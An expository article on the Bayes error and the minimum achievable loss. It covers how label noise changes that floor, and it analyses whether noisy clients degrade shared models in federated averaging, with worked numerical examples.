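# Bayes error: the lowest error any model can reach, and its use in judging learners and explaining weak shared models in decentralised training

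## What the Bayes error is and what it limits

The Bayes error of a classification task is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on it. It is above zero whenever the input does not determine the label. For example, two patients can have identical scans but different diseases, so any classifier that sees only the scans will get some such patients wrong. Statisticians therefore judge a classifier by how far its error exceeds the Bayes error.

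The Bayes error depends on the task. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) expect it to be low for natural images (one network reached a test error of 0.21% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits) and higher for medical images, where even medical technologists can disagree about the right label.

In decentralised training, many data holders train one model together while each keeps its own data. The shared model sometimes performs poorly, and one proposed explanation is that some holders have noisy data with a high Bayes error. Whether this explanation works depends on exactly what the Bayes error limits.

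### Definition

Let X be the input and Y the label, and suppose that some fixed probability distribution generates the pairs. The class probability η_k(x) is the true probability that the label is k when the input is x:

η_k(x) = P(Y = k | X = x)

With two labels one number is enough, and η(x) then means the probability of the positive label. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for each input. At the input x it errs with probability 1 − max_k η_k(x), and the Bayes error R* is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

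R* = E[1 − max_k η_k(X)]

In the two-class case the chance of a mistake is simply the smaller of the two probabilities:

R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

No classifier can have a lower error than the Bayes error. At any input x, a classifier that answers j is wrong with probability 1 − η_j(x), which is at least 1 − max_k η_k(x). If the classifier picks its answer at random, its error at x is a weighted average of such probabilities, so the same bound holds. Averaging over x preserves the inequality. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's size, architecture or training data, so the limit applies to every model.

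The same reasoning shows how much error a model adds by departing from the Bayes classifier. In the two-class case, a classifier that gives the less probable answer at x errs with the larger of the two class probabilities instead of the smaller, which raises its error at x by |2η(x) − 1|. A model's excess error, meaning its expected error minus R*, is therefore the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals |2η(x) − 1| where the model and the Bayes classifier disagree and zero where they agree. Disagreement adds the most error where the label is nearly certain and none where η(x) is exactly one half.

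The error rate counts mistakes and ignores how confident the classifier was. Other measures of loss also have a lowest achievable expected value. A model reaches it by choosing, at each x, the prediction with the smallest expected loss under the true distribution of labels at that x, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

- For the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, the best prediction is the class probabilities themselves. The loss that remains is the conditional entropy, H(Y | X) = E[−Σ_k η_k(X) log η_k(X)].
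- For the squared loss, which applies when Y is a number, the best prediction is the mean of Y given x. The loss that remains is the conditional variance, E[Var(Y | X)].

Both follow from exact identities. The expected log loss at x equals the entropy of the true label distribution plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's probabilities. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The expected squared loss at x equals the variance of the label plus the squared distance between the prediction and the label's mean.

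### An example with three kinds of input

Suppose a filter sorts mail into junk and mail to keep. Messages come in three kinds, and nothing else in a message helps predict how the recipient will label it. The table gives invented shares and probabilities.

| Kind of message | Share of the mail | Chance that the recipient calls it junk (η) | Best answer | Contribution to R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
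| Circulars | 0.5 | 0.95 | junk | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Newsletters | 0.3 | 0.30 | keep | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090 |
| Invitations | 0.2 | 0.50 | either | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100 |

The more probable answer has probability 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 for the three kinds, and their contributions to the error add up to R* = 0.215. A filter with a 24% error rate is therefore 2.5 percentage points above the lowest possible rate. Junking 21% of the newsletters could account for this gap, since each of those decisions adds |2 × 0.3 − 1| = 0.4 errors on average. Nearly half of the 21.5 points come from the invitations, where every answer is equally good and no change to the model can reduce the error.

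A measured error can still fall below R*. On 10,000 test messages, even the Bayes classifier's error rate would vary by about 0.4 points from one test set to the next, so a measured error of 21.2% could be due to chance. Ishida and colleagues suggest reading an error well below 21.5% as a possible sign of overfitting to the test set, meaning that developers have tuned their models to the test data until the measured error no longer reflects performance on new data.

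For the same mailbox, the conditional entropy is about 0.42 (with natural logarithms) and the conditional variance of a 0/1 label is about 0.14. These floors may not rank tasks in the same order as the Bayes error does. A second mailbox, in which the more probable answer always has probability 0.8, has a lower Bayes error (0.20 against 0.215) but a higher conditional entropy (about 0.50 against 0.42). So which of two datasets is noisier can depend on whether noise is measured by entropy or error.

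### Where the rest of a model's error comes from

Why would a real filter stop at 24%? Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error into parts with separate causes. Training searches some family of functions, for instance everything that one network can compute with different weights. The best member of the family may still be worse than the Bayes classifier, and this gap is the approximation error. The training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best is usually not the family's best on the whole population, and this adds the estimation error. Then the training algorithm stops before it has found even that best fit, which adds the optimisation error. Altogether:

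model's error = R* + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Suppose the best function in the filter's family errs on 22.3% of all mail, the function that best fits the training set errs on 23.7%, and the function the algorithm returned errs on 24%. Then the 2.5 points of excess error consist of 0.8 points of approximation error, 1.4 of estimation error and 0.3 of optimisation error.

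In Bottou and Bousquet's account, a larger model family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, more training examples lower the estimation error, and a less accurate optimiser raises the optimisation error but saves time. When computing time rather than data is the limit, a less accurate optimiser may reach a lower total error because it gets through more examples. The optimisation error can be negative, because it is a difference between errors on the population, while the algorithm only reduces the error on the training set.

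Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that methods as flexible as deep networks can come so close to the best possible predictor that the approximation error nearly disappears, while the uncertainty from limited data tends to be high. Giordano (2023), in *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction*, notes that theorists can bound the estimation error, which comes from limited data, but have trouble even estimating the approximation error, because R* is unknown.

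*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the current theory for neural networks and uses the same three sources of error, with the Bayes risk (the general name for the floor under any loss) as the baseline. Its basic result is that the expected excess is at most the approximation error, plus twice the expected size of the largest gap between training loss and true loss for any model in the family, plus the optimisation error. The expected excess is therefore small when all three terms are small, but the bound does not measure how much each term contributes in a trained network.

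The split applies to one loss at a time. Networks usually train on the log loss, while people report the error rate. A network can improve its probabilities, and so its log loss, without changing any of its answers.

### Irreducible relative to what?

Textbooks call the Bayes error irreducible. Researchers call the uncertainty behind it aleatoric and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the learner does not yet know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word.

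More training data does not change R*, because its formula does not include the number of examples. Extra data affects only the estimation error. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish the difficulty caused by having few samples from the difficulty inherent in the distribution. They point out that even if someone knew the Bayes error of a task exactly, a model trained on a given number of examples might be very unlikely to reach it.

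The Bayes error R* can change only if the task changes. It is defined for a particular set of input features, population, way of producing labels and loss.

**Features.** An invertible change of the features leaves R* where it was, as Theisen and colleagues prove. The reason is simple: if one can recover x from the transformed input, then knowing one is as good as knowing the other, and the class probabilities stay the same. Rescaling an image or encrypting it with a known key changes nothing, although the encrypted version would be far harder to learn from. (The Bayes error is a limit on what the input permits, with no allowance for how difficult the rule is to find.)

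Discarding information, by contrast, can raise R* but never lower it. Merging several inputs averages their class probabilities, and the largest entry of an average is never bigger than the average of the largest entries. If the filter can no longer tell circulars from newsletters, its best policy is to junk both, and R* rises from 21.5% to 33.5%. If it instead confuses circulars with invitations, R* stays the same, because junking both was already a best answer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows the effect with two classes that are well separated on two features but overlap when one feature is missing.

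A better measurement can therefore lower R*. Suppose the filter learns whether the recipient knows the sender, and this splits the invitations into equal halves, with a 10% chance of junk in one half and 90% in the other. The invitations' contribution to R* falls from 10 points to 2, and R* drops to 13.5%. The error falls on average, but the outcome for an individual input can become less certain. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, gives a property example in which the listed features put the probability of a sale near zero, but adding the location "Park Avenue Penthouse" moves it closer to one half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also warn that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so a richer input can lower R* and still leave a model trained on the same number of examples further above it.

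The Bayes error R* is an average over inputs, so it changes with the mix of inputs in the population. In an office where 80% of the mail is circulars and the other two kinds make up 10% each, R* is 12%, although each message is as hard to judge as before.

The label Y is whatever the labelling process records, so the Bayes error depends on that process. If three people judge each message independently, each with the probabilities in the table, and the majority decides, the lowest possible error against the majority label is about 16.8% instead of 21.5%. Label noise, meaning recorded labels that differ from the true ones, also changes the class probabilities of the recorded labels and therefore the Bayes error.

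**Loss.** The two mailboxes above already showed that error rate and entropy can disagree about which task is harder.

Researchers define "irreducible" error differently, and some disputes about it come from this difference. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two usages. Some researchers call an error irreducible if no model in the chosen family can remove it, however much data is available. Others reserve the word for uncertainty that no possible model could reduce, because the input lacks the information. The Bayes error is irreducible in the second, stricter sense. Under the first, a straight-line classifier's failure on a curved boundary would count as irreducible, although a better choice of model would fix it.

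*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one may collect. It describes a case in which no amount of data from the setting where the model will operate removes the uncertainty, but one sample from elsewhere does. Someone who only collects more of the same data could mistake such an uncertainty for a high Bayes error. A model's failure to improve with more data is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that it has reached R*.

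### Federated learning and the claim about noisy clients

The discussion so far concerns one distribution and one learner, but decentralised training has many of both. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced its best-known form, federated learning. Their motivating example was phones, which hold photos and typed messages that would be useful for training image and language models but are private and often too large to collect. In their design, the data holders, called clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server, which coordinates the training.

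Their standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg, proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, for one or more passes.
3. The clients return their changed models, and the server averages the weights of the networks to make the new shared model.

In the average, client k has weight n_k/n, where n_k is the number of its examples and n is the total. A client with 8,000 of 10,000 examples therefore has a weight of 0.8. The rule matches the objective that the method tries to minimise:

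f(w) = Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k(w)

Here w denotes the model's weights and F_k(w) is the average loss on client k's examples. Weighting each client's average by n_k/n makes f the average loss over all clients' examples, so every example counts equally. The goal of FedAvg is therefore the model one would get by training on the pooled data.

A shared model may miss the Bayes error because of how it was trained, even when there is no noise in anyone's data. Averaging the weights of two neural networks is not the same as averaging their predictions, and the result could be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two digit classifiers trained on separate samples of 600 MNIST images. When the two started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same weights, it had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either original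 network. FedAvg relies on the second case, since all clients in a round start from the same shared model.

The clients' data also differ. One user's photos or messages do not represent the whole population, as McMahan and colleagues stress, and some users have far more of them than others. So each client has its own class probabilities and its own Bayes error, called the local Bayes error. In *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, Carey and Wu (2025) argue that a client with a large, noisy dataset has a high local Bayes error, which no training can remove. They conclude that because FedAvg gives the largest client the most weight, such a client makes the shared model worse for every client, including itself.

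## Theory: how label noise changes the lowest possible error

Carey and Wu's argument is about clients with noisy data. A client's labels can be noisy because the input is ambiguous, or because it has a definite correct label that was recorded wrongly, for example when an annotator misread a clear scan or clicked the wrong button. Correcting the records removes the mislabelling but leaves the ambiguity.

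In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) start from a clean distribution, which generates inputs with their true labels and may already leave some labels uncertain. They define noise as the further uncertainty that the labelling process adds. A classifier's clean error is how often it disagrees with the true label, and its noisy error is how often it disagrees with the recorded one. Each has its own lowest possible value, so a task with mislabelled data has both a clean and a noisy Bayes error.

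Nobody can distinguish label noise from class overlap using only the inputs and recorded labels. In an example from *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), two classes never overlap, but the labelling process flips 30% of the labels. Now suppose the labels are all correct, but each input belongs to its more likely class only 70% of the time. Both tasks can produce exactly the same data, with a measured Bayes error of 0.3. Careful annotation would reduce this error to zero in the first task but would not change it in the second. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) uses this equivalence to treat data with overlapping classes as a noisy version of an ideal dataset in which the Bayes classifier assigned every label.

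### Flips at a constant rate

The simplest kind of label noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, flips each of two labels with the same probability ρ < 1/2, whatever the input and whatever the true label. A classifier can then disagree with the recorded label in two ways:

- It is wrong about the true label and the record is correct. This has probability (1 − ρ) × clean error.
- It is right about the true label and the record is flipped. This has probability ρ × (1 − clean error).

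(If the classifier is wrong and the record is flipped, they agree.) Adding the two gives

noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × clean error

Manwani and Sastry prove this formula, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the short version above. The formula holds for every classifier. Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the classifier with the lowest clean error also has the lowest noisy error, so the Bayes classifier stays the same. The Bayes error rises from R* to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R*.

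For example, if a task has a clean Bayes error of 0.02 and 30% of its labels are flipped, the noisy Bayes error is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308. A model with a clean error of 0.05 has an error of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 against the recorded labels. That looks poor, but the model is only 3 percentage points worse than the best possible classifier on the true labels and 1.2 points worse on the recorded ones.

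The same noisy Bayes error can come from very different mixtures of ambiguity and mislabelling:

| Noise rate ρ | Clean Bayes error | Noisy Bayes error | Part that perfect records would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.308 | 0.128 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.308 | 0.288 |
| 0.308 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

Diochnos notes that, with enough data, one can estimate ρ from the best model's noisy error. This works when the input determines the true label and the model family contains the right rule, as in the last row of the table. In the other rows, the estimate would count ambiguity as mislabelling.

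Label noise that does not change the Bayes classifier still makes it harder to find. The noise shrinks the differences in error between classifiers by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so a learner needs more examples to tell them apart. In Diochnos's bound for a finite family of classifiers, the number of examples sufficient for a given clean error grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 times the number for clean labels at ρ = 0.3 and 100 times at ρ = 0.45. With a dataset of fixed size, noise therefore tends to produce a worse model by raising the estimation error, even though the lowest achievable clean error is unchanged. At ρ = 1/2 the recorded labels carry no information, and every classifier has a noisy error of one half.

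### More than two classes

With K classes, uniform noise replaces the true label with probability ρ, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels is equally likely. The formula changes slightly, because a classifier that is wrong about the truth can now be wrong about the record as well. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version for a family of losses, which for the error rate becomes

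noisy error = ρ + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × clean error

The factor in front of the clean error is positive as long as ρ < (K − 1)/K, and under that condition the Bayes classifier is unchanged. With ten classes the limit is 90% wrong labels. This sounds implausible until one counts: if 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct label still appears 20% of the time, while each of the nine others appears about 9% of the time. (Some papers instead give the probability p of redrawing a label at random from all K classes, which sometimes returns the correct one. As *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, the noise rate is then (K − 1)p/K, so redrawing half the labels of a ten-class dataset makes 45% of them wrong.)

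*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that the even spread is necessary as well as sufficient. If the noise favours some wrong labels over others, the best rule changes for at least one clean distribution. The noise rate may still vary from input to input. In the paper's simulations, simple models trained on noisy labels came close to the Bayes error until the noise rate reached the limit, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for the ten digits of MNIST. Their error then rose sharply.

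The requirement is weaker when each input has one definite class. Zhu and colleagues prove that label noise then leaves the best rule unchanged if and only if the correct label remains the most common recorded label for each class at each input. Wrong labels need not be spread evenly, so cats may be recorded as dogs far more often than as lorries.

### When the flips depend on the class

Recipients of junk mail often don't bother to report it. Suppose they leave 40% of junk messages unmarked and never mark a message they wanted, and a company trains its filter on the marks. The noise now depends on the class, with a flip rate ρ₊ = 0.4 for junk (the positive class) and ρ₋ = 0 for the rest. The probability that the record is positive becomes

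noisy η(x) = (1 − ρ₊) η(x) + ρ₋ (1 − η(x))

which here is 0.6 η(x). The best rule against the recorded labels answers "junk" when this exceeds one half, so when η(x) > 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general threshold, (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

A kind of message that is junk 75% of the time is now marked as junk only 45% of the time. A filter that matches the marks as well as possible therefore keeps these messages and is wrong about 75% of them, whereas the clean Bayes classifier would be wrong about 25%. Circulars that are junk 95% of the time are marked as junk 57% of the time, so the filter still rejects them. This type of noise changes the filter's decision only for inputs with η between 0.5 and 0.833, where the labels were already ambiguous.

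Class-dependent label noise can also lower the measured Bayes error. Suppose a group of messages is junk exactly half the time, so no filter can have an error below 50% against the truth. If the noise leaves only 30% of them marked as junk, a filter that always keeps them has an error of 30% against the marks. With class-dependent noise, a lower measured Bayes error therefore does not mean better labels. Flips at a constant rate never lower the measured Bayes error.

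One can undo the shift if the flip rates are known. In the example, the filter should answer "junk" whenever the probability of a junk mark exceeds 0.3, which happens exactly when η > 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues get this threshold by giving a weight of 0.7 to missing a marked message and 0.3 to rejecting an unmarked one. They prove that the weighted error on noisy data is a linear function of the clean error, so minimising one minimises the other. In practice they choose the weight by cross-validation, without knowing the flip rates.

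The noise does not change the order of the inputs either, since a higher η always means a higher noisy η. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use this to show that for two other measures, the best rule is the same on clean and noisy data, so finding it does not require knowing the flip rates. These measures are the balanced error, which averages the error rates on the two classes, and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative.

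### When the flips depend on the input

Annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. One might expect this to distort the best rule, but it need not. If the flip rate ρ(x) varies with the input, stays below one half and is the same for both true labels, then

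noisy η(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − 1/2)

The two sides have the same sign, so label noise does not change which label is more probable at each input. Menon and colleagues (2016) prove that the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers are the same in this case. This result can fail in two ways.

The flip rate may depend on both the input and its true label. For example, radiologists might miss faint tumours but almost never report a tumour in a healthy patient. If an input is positive 90% of the time, 45% of its positives are recorded as negative, and its negatives are always recorded correctly, then only 49.5% of its records are positive. The best rule for predicting the records therefore switches to "negative", even though both flip rates are below one half. Flip rates below one half, chosen separately for each input, can move the boundary anywhere except past inputs whose true label is certain.

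The learner may also be limited to a family of rules that does not contain the Bayes classifier. In an example by Manwani and Sastry, a curve separates the points perfectly, but the learner can only draw straight lines. The best line for the true labels misclassifies two points. They then give three points a flip rate of 40%, and one of the two misclassified points a rate of 12.5%. A mistake at a point adds an amount proportional to 1 − 2ρ(x) to the noisy error, and this factor is 0.2 at each of the three noisy points and 0.75 at the cleaner point. A different line, which misclassifies four points, now has the lower noisy error.

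Even label flips at a constant rate can hurt a restricted family of models trained on a substitute for the error rate. Menon and colleagues (2016) cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that minimising certain common convex losses over linear rules can produce classifiers little better than guessing. Flexible networks are less exposed to this because they can approximate any rule. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that networks trained on noisy labels, with no correction, reach the Bayes error asymptotically when the noise is uniform and below (K − 1)/K. Because this result is asymptotic, it does not guarantee that a real client with a limited number of examples will reach the Bayes error.

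More noisy data doesn't remove the error that arises where the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers differ. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the two may disagree on a share ε of the inputs, then for any learning method there is a problem on which its expected excess clean error is at least (1 − 1/K)ε, however many noisy examples it has. Im and Grigas derive a similar lower bound, proportional to the noise level, in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023). This error adds to the clean Bayes error, and correct labels for the affected inputs would remove it.

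Zhu and colleagues estimated ε for CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but they conjecture that the two Bayes classifiers disagree on at most 4% of the images. They also trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images. It classified 95.7% of the test images correctly after training on the noisiest labels, compared with about 98.7% after training on the less noisy sets. Clean accuracy fell by about three points, even though errors by real annotators are neither uniform nor independent of the image.

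### Bounded noise

Theorists often make a weaker assumption than a constant flip rate, called *bounded noise* or Massart noise. The probability that the recorded label differs from the Bayes classifier's answer may vary between inputs, but it never exceeds some bound ρ_max < 1/2. Equivalently, |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h at every input x, where h = 1 − 2ρ_max and η(x) is the probability that the recorded label is positive. This excludes inputs where the two labels are equally or almost equally likely.

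Under this condition, a model needs fewer examples to learn. In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec show that the excess error shrinks roughly as √(V/n) without the condition and roughly as V/(nh) with it, where n is the number of examples and V measures the size of the model family. With V = 100, n = 10,000 and ρ_max = 0.3, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.025, up to constants and logarithms.

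The Bayes error is the average of the individual noise rates, so it can lie anywhere from 0 to the bound ρ_max. Reaching it may be computationally hard even with enough data. In *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Nasser and Tiegel (2022) study linear classifiers and the large class of algorithms that use data only through estimated averages. They prove that no efficient algorithm in this class can guarantee an error below ρ_max, even if the Bayes error is close to zero and the great majority of examples carry no noise. So a linear learner that stops at 30% error on data with a 30% noise bound may be far above the Bayes error.

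Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study several data sources that share one Bayes classifier but have different noise. They find that even checking whether a given classifier is within ε of the best possible error takes on the order of 1/ε² examples from each source, unless learning that source separately takes fewer. The learner needs still more examples if it doesn't know each source's Bayes error and must come within ε of it on every source. Sharing a Bayes classifier therefore saves less data than one might hope, because the learner still has to find out how noisy each source is.

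### Noisy scores and true accuracy

A Bayes error measured on noisy labels limits a model's score against those labels. It doesn't limit the model's accuracy against the truth. The labels in the *test set* decide which Bayes error applies, as the earlier example with 30% flipped labels shows:

| Test labels | Lowest possible error | Error of the example model | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
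| Recorded, with 30% flipped | 30.8% | 32% | 1.2 points |

The training labels do not appear in the table. A model trained on flipped labels can still have a clean error of 5%, or 2%, when the noisy Bayes error is 30.8%. Someone who compared the 5% with the 30.8% would wrongly conclude that the model had beaten the Bayes error.

Noisy test labels also make models harder to compare. On 10,000 test examples, the example model's error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with noisy labels and 0.2 points with true labels. Its gap to the best classifier is about 2.6 standard deviations with noisy labels and about 14 with true ones.

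Ushio and colleagues report a real case of this mismatch. CIFAR-10's labels in effect describe the photographs before they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each shrunken test image, which gives a probability for every label, but the low resolution made the images harder to label. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a Bayes error estimated from these probabilities was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a standard image network, which got only 0.05% of the images wrong. The estimate reflected how uncertain people were about tiny images, while the network was scored against the original labels.

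### Why training error can go below the Bayes error

The Bayes error is an average over new inputs and newly drawn labels, whereas the labels in a training set are already fixed, and a large enough model can memorise them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that no classifier could get below 90% error on new examples. Standard networks still reached zero training loss, and they also fitted the training set perfectly at every intermediate level of corruption. The same networks have low test error when trained on the original labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents this contrast as a puzzle for the classical account of overfitting.

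So a low training error is not evidence of low label noise. A client with 30% wrong labels, and so a noisy Bayes error of 0.3, may report a training error of zero. The memorised mistakes can still cause errors on new inputs. In a task with definite true labels, 30% flips and plenty of data, a rule that copies the recorded label of the most similar training example has zero training error. On a new input it copies a wrong label 30% of the time, so its clean error is 30% and its noisy error is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 42%. The clean Bayes error is zero, so all 30 points are excess error, which a majority vote over many neighbours would remove.

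Zhu and colleagues saw the same difference between real models. When they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, end to end on CIFAR, its accuracy on clean test images fell steadily as the training labels got noisier. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on features learned without those labels hardly changed.

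## Theory: when one noisy client makes a shared model worse

Carey and Wu claim that a large, noisy client harms the shared model. This claim depends on one inference, that the client's parameters must be sub-optimal because uncertain labels raise its minimum loss.

Carey and Wu propose weighting clients by uncertainty instead of dataset size. Each client first trains a model alone and computes v, the average entropy of that model's predicted probabilities on its training data. The server can then weight each client's average loss by 1/v, which gives more weight to clients with clear labels, or by v, which gives more weight to clients with uncertain ones. Carey and Wu treat all sources of uncertainty alike, so measurement errors and inputs that do not determine the label both count as low data quality.

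A client with a high minimum loss can still pull the shared model towards the optimal parameters. Whether it does depends on the kind of noise and the amount of data.

### A high minimum loss does not move the minimum

Write w for the parameters of the shared model. Client k's expected loss splits into its minimum and an excess:

F_k(w) = R*_k + E_k(w)

With client weights α_k, which are n_k/n in FedAvg, the shared model minimises

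Σ_k α_k F_k(w) = Σ_k α_k R*_k + Σ_k α_k E_k(w)

The first sum on the right does not contain w. It raises the loss that the server sees, but its gradient is zero, so the best w is the same whether the R*_k are large or small. (This fails for objectives that depend on the size of each client's loss, such as minimising the largest one.)

For example, suppose two clients measure the same quantity μ. Client A's measurements have variance 25 and client B's have variance 1. The model is a single number w, trained on squared loss, so F_A(w) = 25 + (w − μ)² and F_B(w) = 1 + (w − μ)². With client weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the objective is 22.6 + (w − μ)². With equal weights it is 13 + (w − μ)². Both objectives have their minimum at w = μ, which is also the best value of w for each client.

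The same holds for classification when the clients have the same class probabilities η(x) but different inputs. For example, one hospital may have more blurry scans than another, and so a higher local Bayes error. If the model family is flexible enough to contain the Bayes classifier, a single model is best for both hospitals, and the client weights only change how often each kind of scan appears. Carey and Wu's experiments come close to this case, because their noisier clients held more ambiguous images. A small model may be unable to fit all the scans, and the weights then determine which hospital's scans it fits well. This is approximation error, which could occur even with clean labels.

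Label flips change the excess error in the opposite direction to the one Carey and Wu's argument suggests. If a client's labels flip at a constant rate ρ, every classifier's excess error on the recorded labels is 1 − 2ρ times its excess error on the true labels. Suppose client A has 90% of the data and a flip rate of 40%, client B has clean labels, and both see the same kinds of input. A classifier that makes one more mistake per 100 true labels raises the pooled error by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points through A and by 0.1 points through B. Client A therefore accounts for 64% of the increase, compared with 90% if its labels were clean, and the same mistakes raise the error on both clients' data.

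Training usually minimises the log loss, and by that measure the shared model is worse for client B. The best shared model for the log loss predicts the pooled class probabilities. For an input with a true η of 0.95, client A's records are positive 59% of the time, so the pooled probability is 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.626. The shared model still predicts the right class, but it is much less confident than it should be for client B. Client B's log loss on such inputs rises from 0.20 to 0.49, and more data does not reduce it. Carey and Wu's conclusion therefore holds here for the quality of the probabilities, although the error rate does not change.

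### With limited data, noise adds variance

Real clients have limited data, and a noisy client's average loss is a less reliable guide to the right parameters. Suppose client A has 900 measurements with variance 25 and client B has 100 with variance 1. The mean of A's data has variance 25/900 = 0.0278 as an estimate of μ, and the mean of B's has variance 1/100 = 0.01. If the server gives A's mean the weight α and B's the weight 1 − α, the combined estimate has variance

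α² × 0.0278 + (1 − α)² × 0.01

| Client weights | Weight of A | Variance of the shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By dataset size, as in FedAvg | 0.90 | 0.0226 |
| Client B alone | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.0094 |
| Proportional to 1/σ² | 0.04 | 0.0093 |
| Proportional to n/σ² | 0.26 | 0.0074 |

Here the noisy client harms the shared model. With weighting by size, the shared model has more than twice the variance client B would have alone. Client A still gains from joining, since its own mean has a higher variance of 0.0278, but it would gain much more with better weights.

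The best rule gives each client a weight proportional to n/σ², its number of examples divided by its noise variance. These weights minimise Σ_k α_k² σ_k²/n_k when the weights must sum to one. Under this rule, client A counts as 900/25 = 36 clean measurements and client B as 100. Weighting by 1/σ² alone ignores dataset size and gives A too little weight. Carey and Wu's 1/v rule also leaves out dataset size.

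Similarly, by the scaling in Diochnos's bound, 900 examples with 40% of the labels flipped are worth about 36 clean ones, because 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is 25 when ρ = 0.4.

A large noisy client is not necessarily worse than a small one. In the two-client example, weighting by size is worse than leaving client A out only if

σ_A²/σ_B² > 2 + n_A/n_B

When client A has nine times as much data as client B, it makes the shared estimate worse than B's own only if its variance is more than 11 times B's. With equal amounts of data, a variance ratio above 3 is enough. If the ratio is 25 and B has 100 measurements, the shared estimate is worst when A has 92 measurements, with a variance of 0.065. Beyond 2,300 measurements from A, the shared estimate is better than B's own. Carey and Wu are right that size-based weights can be poor, but in this example a noisy client with a very large amount of data does no harm,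 because averaging removes most of its noise.

The harm also shrinks as all clients collect more data. With ten times as many measurements at both clients, the variance is 0.00226 when weighting by size and 0.001 when using client B alone. The ratio is the same, but the difference falls from 0.0126 to 0.00126, and it tends to zero as the data grow.

Scaman, Even and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods for Statistical Learning with Data-Dependent Oracles*, give a general version of this trade-off. They consider a learner that combines gradients from clients with weights q_k, and they bound the squared error of the combined gradient by

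d(D, D_q)² + Σ_k q_k² V_k/n_k

Here D is the distribution the model should perform well on, D_q is the weighted mixture of the clients' distributions, d is a distance between the two, and V_k is the largest variance of a gradient over client k's data. If the distance is zero for all weights, the best q_k is proportional to n_k/V_k, as in the example. Otherwise, shifting weight to a cleaner client lowers the variance but may move the mixture away from the target. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, they use this trade-off to derive an upper bound on the excess loss. They leave open how close the bound is to the best possible one in the federated case.

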